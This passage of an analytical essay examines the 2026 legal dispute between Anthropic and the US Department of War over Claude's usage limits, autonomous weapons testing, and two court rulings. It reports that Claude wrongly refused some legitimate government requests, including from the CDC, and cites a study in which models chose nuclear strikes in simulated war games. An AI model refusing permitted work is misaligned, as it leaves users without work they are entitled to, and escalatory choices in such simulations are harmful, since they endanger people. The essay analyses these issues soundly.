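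ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives a fuller technical reason. Older automated weapons follow programmed rules, so engineers can work out why one fired, even when the result was a tragedy. Developers train modern models instead of programming them, and can't reliably predict what the models will do in conditions unlike their training. ARI is especially concerned about moving autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence into cities and ground combat. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

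This argument is convincing for open-ended combat, where many situations will be untested and the enemy will look for inputs that fool the system. But the signatories have experience building AI models, which doesn't necessarily make them experts on weapons, and their brief offers expert opinion in place of a trial. "Fully autonomous lethal targeting" also includes easier cases. Firing only at incoming missiles over open sea is a much simpler task than telling combatants from civilians.

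### The Department's case

The Department's first argument is that in a democracy, elected officials, legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do. Commanders are legally accountable for their decisions, unlike a supplier's executives. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an operation might depend on the private policies of a dozen companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

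Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, told the San Francisco court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been a bad one, because nobody defending a ship should have to wait for a company's permission, even if the company always gives it.

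The second argument is that the Department has its own tests and reviews. Before each new version of Claude goes into operational use, the Department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise this work. The Department also knows its missions far better than Anthropic can, since many are secret. Even if "all lawful uses" were allowed, the Department's directive on autonomous weapons would still require realistic testing.

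Authority and testing together are good reasons to give the operator the final say, but they don't show that Claude is ready for military use. A use can be lawful even if the model isn't reliable enough for it, and testing a model's answers to prompts is only a small part of testing a weapon.

The third argument is that a supplier's restrictions can make a system unreliable. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

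To someone doing an urgent task, a wrongful refusal is a failure like any other, and it may be hard to foresee. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, such as weighing helpfulness against the risk of harm and respecting privacy. A commander can read a contract, but can't easily predict from these principles which requests Claude will refuse.

The Department's worry grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the court's opinion, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the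 designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

Anthropic answered that it can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems. The Department eventually stopped relying on the argument that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic could train future versions differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted this concern because the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair engineering point, since tests of the old version don't show what a new one will refuse.

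Operators can measure that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Department gives a new version 3,000 realistic requests and it wrongly refuses six, or 0.2 percent. If a mission depends on 50 such requests and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5 percent

That would be a good reason to ask for retraining, keep a second model ready or choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to delete the two bans. The bans were contract terms, which can't make software refuse anything, and deleting them would not have changed Claude's training.

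The Department also emphasizes that Claude is unpredictable, but if it is too unpredictable to rely on for supervised work, there is even less reason to trust it with a weapon by itself. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The San Francisco court recorded the Department's concession that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which weakens any reply that the Department distrusts this supplier in particular.

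### Critics who wanted stricter limits

In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supported neither party, five human rights and technology groups argued that both sides were missing the greater danger posed by systems that recommend targets to people. One such system is Maven, a US military targeting system that used Claude at the time of the dispute. Anthropic's limits allowed this kind of use because a person still made the decision.

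The groups argue that AI has cut the time from identifying a target to striking it from days or weeks to seconds, which leaves people too little time for the checks that the laws of war require. Doing those checks properly would use up much of the time saved, so the groups conclude that the military can keep the extra speed only if it skips the checks.

That conclusion is too sweeping, because AI might save time on gathering and sorting information without shortening the legal review. But the concern is sound. If an analyst has to approve 100 targets an hour, each one gets 36 seconds, and the system may be close to fully autonomous in practice. A limit on "fully autonomous" weapons should therefore specify how much time and information the reviewer has.

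Some of the groups' other evidence is less direct. They cite a study in which leading models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4, chose nuclear strikes in 95 percent of simulated war games. The result is alarming, but playing a national leader in a game is a very different task from sorting satellite images. They also mention the US bombing of a girls' school in Iran, which reports blamed on outdated targeting data. The bombing shows how bad data can kill people, but it doesn't establish that Claude contributed.

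### Two rulings under two statutes

The Department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. These are the main differences between the rulings:

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
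| Whether open restrictions count | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
| Free speech | The Department punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The company should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The designation stays in force |

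In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the Department's explanation hard to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a security threat, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude, a step that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The judge also found no sign that the Department had seriously considered less drastic measures. Her ruling left the Department free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

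The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Department. Judges Katsas and Rao wrote that the legal definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves and could therefore deny the Department functions it needs. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower statute. But the statutes' different wording only partly explains the different rulings, because the two courts also disagreed about why the Department had acted.

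Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate deception. In her view, Congress hadn't meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

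Her concern matters for operating envelopes generally, because a supplier will be less willing to declare its product's limits, as the Ariane inquiry wanted, if an unwelcome limit can get the supplier labelled a security threat. The operator must still be able to reject a product whose limits don't suit it. Anthropic agreed in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

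Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition also repeats the company's objections about notice, due process and free speech. It was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

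### Evidence on whether Claude is safe for the excluded uses

Both courts had to decide whether the Department had followed the statutes and the Constitution, not whether Claude is safe for the uses that Anthropic excluded. Neither Anthropic's victory in San Francisco nor its defeat in Washington therefore shows whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Before any testing, the two sides would have had to define a specific use, because "lethal autonomous warfare" is too broad to test. In a hypothetical example, the military wants a system built on Claude to defend a desert airfield against attack drones without a person approving each shot. The definition would fix the model version, the sensors, the types of target, the weather and a zone of 3 kilometres around the airfield. It would also set a fallback, such as holding fire and alerting the crew. A good test result would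 not show whether the system could be relied on to fire at people or to operate in a city.

The tests would then have to resemble the real job, with dust, jammed signals, decoys, rescue helicopters and skilled testers trying to fool the system. Testers would count two kinds of failure: firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft, and failing to stop an attacking drone, including when Claude refused to fire at it. The same trial would therefore address both Anthropic's concern about reliability and the Department's concern about built-in restrictions. Trained crews should face the same situations, since Amodei compared autonomous weapons with professional troops.

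Both sides would also have to agree on a margin before seeing the results. If 40 friendly or civilian aircraft pass the airfield each day, that is 14,600 a year. A system that wrongly fired at one in 10,000 of them would do so about three times every two years. To average no more than one error in 20 years, it could make at most one in 292,000 encounters. By the rule of three, testers would need about 876,000 encounters without an error to support that limit.

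Most of those encounters would have to be simulated, and no simulator exactly reproduces a real attack. The two sides might therefore require an error rate ten times lower in simulation, which would take nearly nine million error-free encounters to demonstrate. They might also use live trials to check the simulator. If this testing proved impractical, they could add a simple guard outside the model that blocks fire at any aircraft sending a recognised identification signal. The guard would need its own tests, because an enemy could fake the signal and a friendly aircraft's transmitter could fail.

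With such a plan, the contract could have banned each autonomous use until a particular version of Claude passed the agreed tests. The Department wouldn't have needed Anthropic's permission in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic wouldn't have had to support an untested use. The joint research that Amodei says he offered would have been a natural place to start. Even if the talks had still failed, both sides would have known whether they disagreed about Claude's failure rate or about what failure rate was acceptable.

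No similar test could settle the dispute over surveillance. Americans could reasonably object to Claude compiling profiles of them as intended, even if it had passed a test of how rarely it collects more data than the user asked for.
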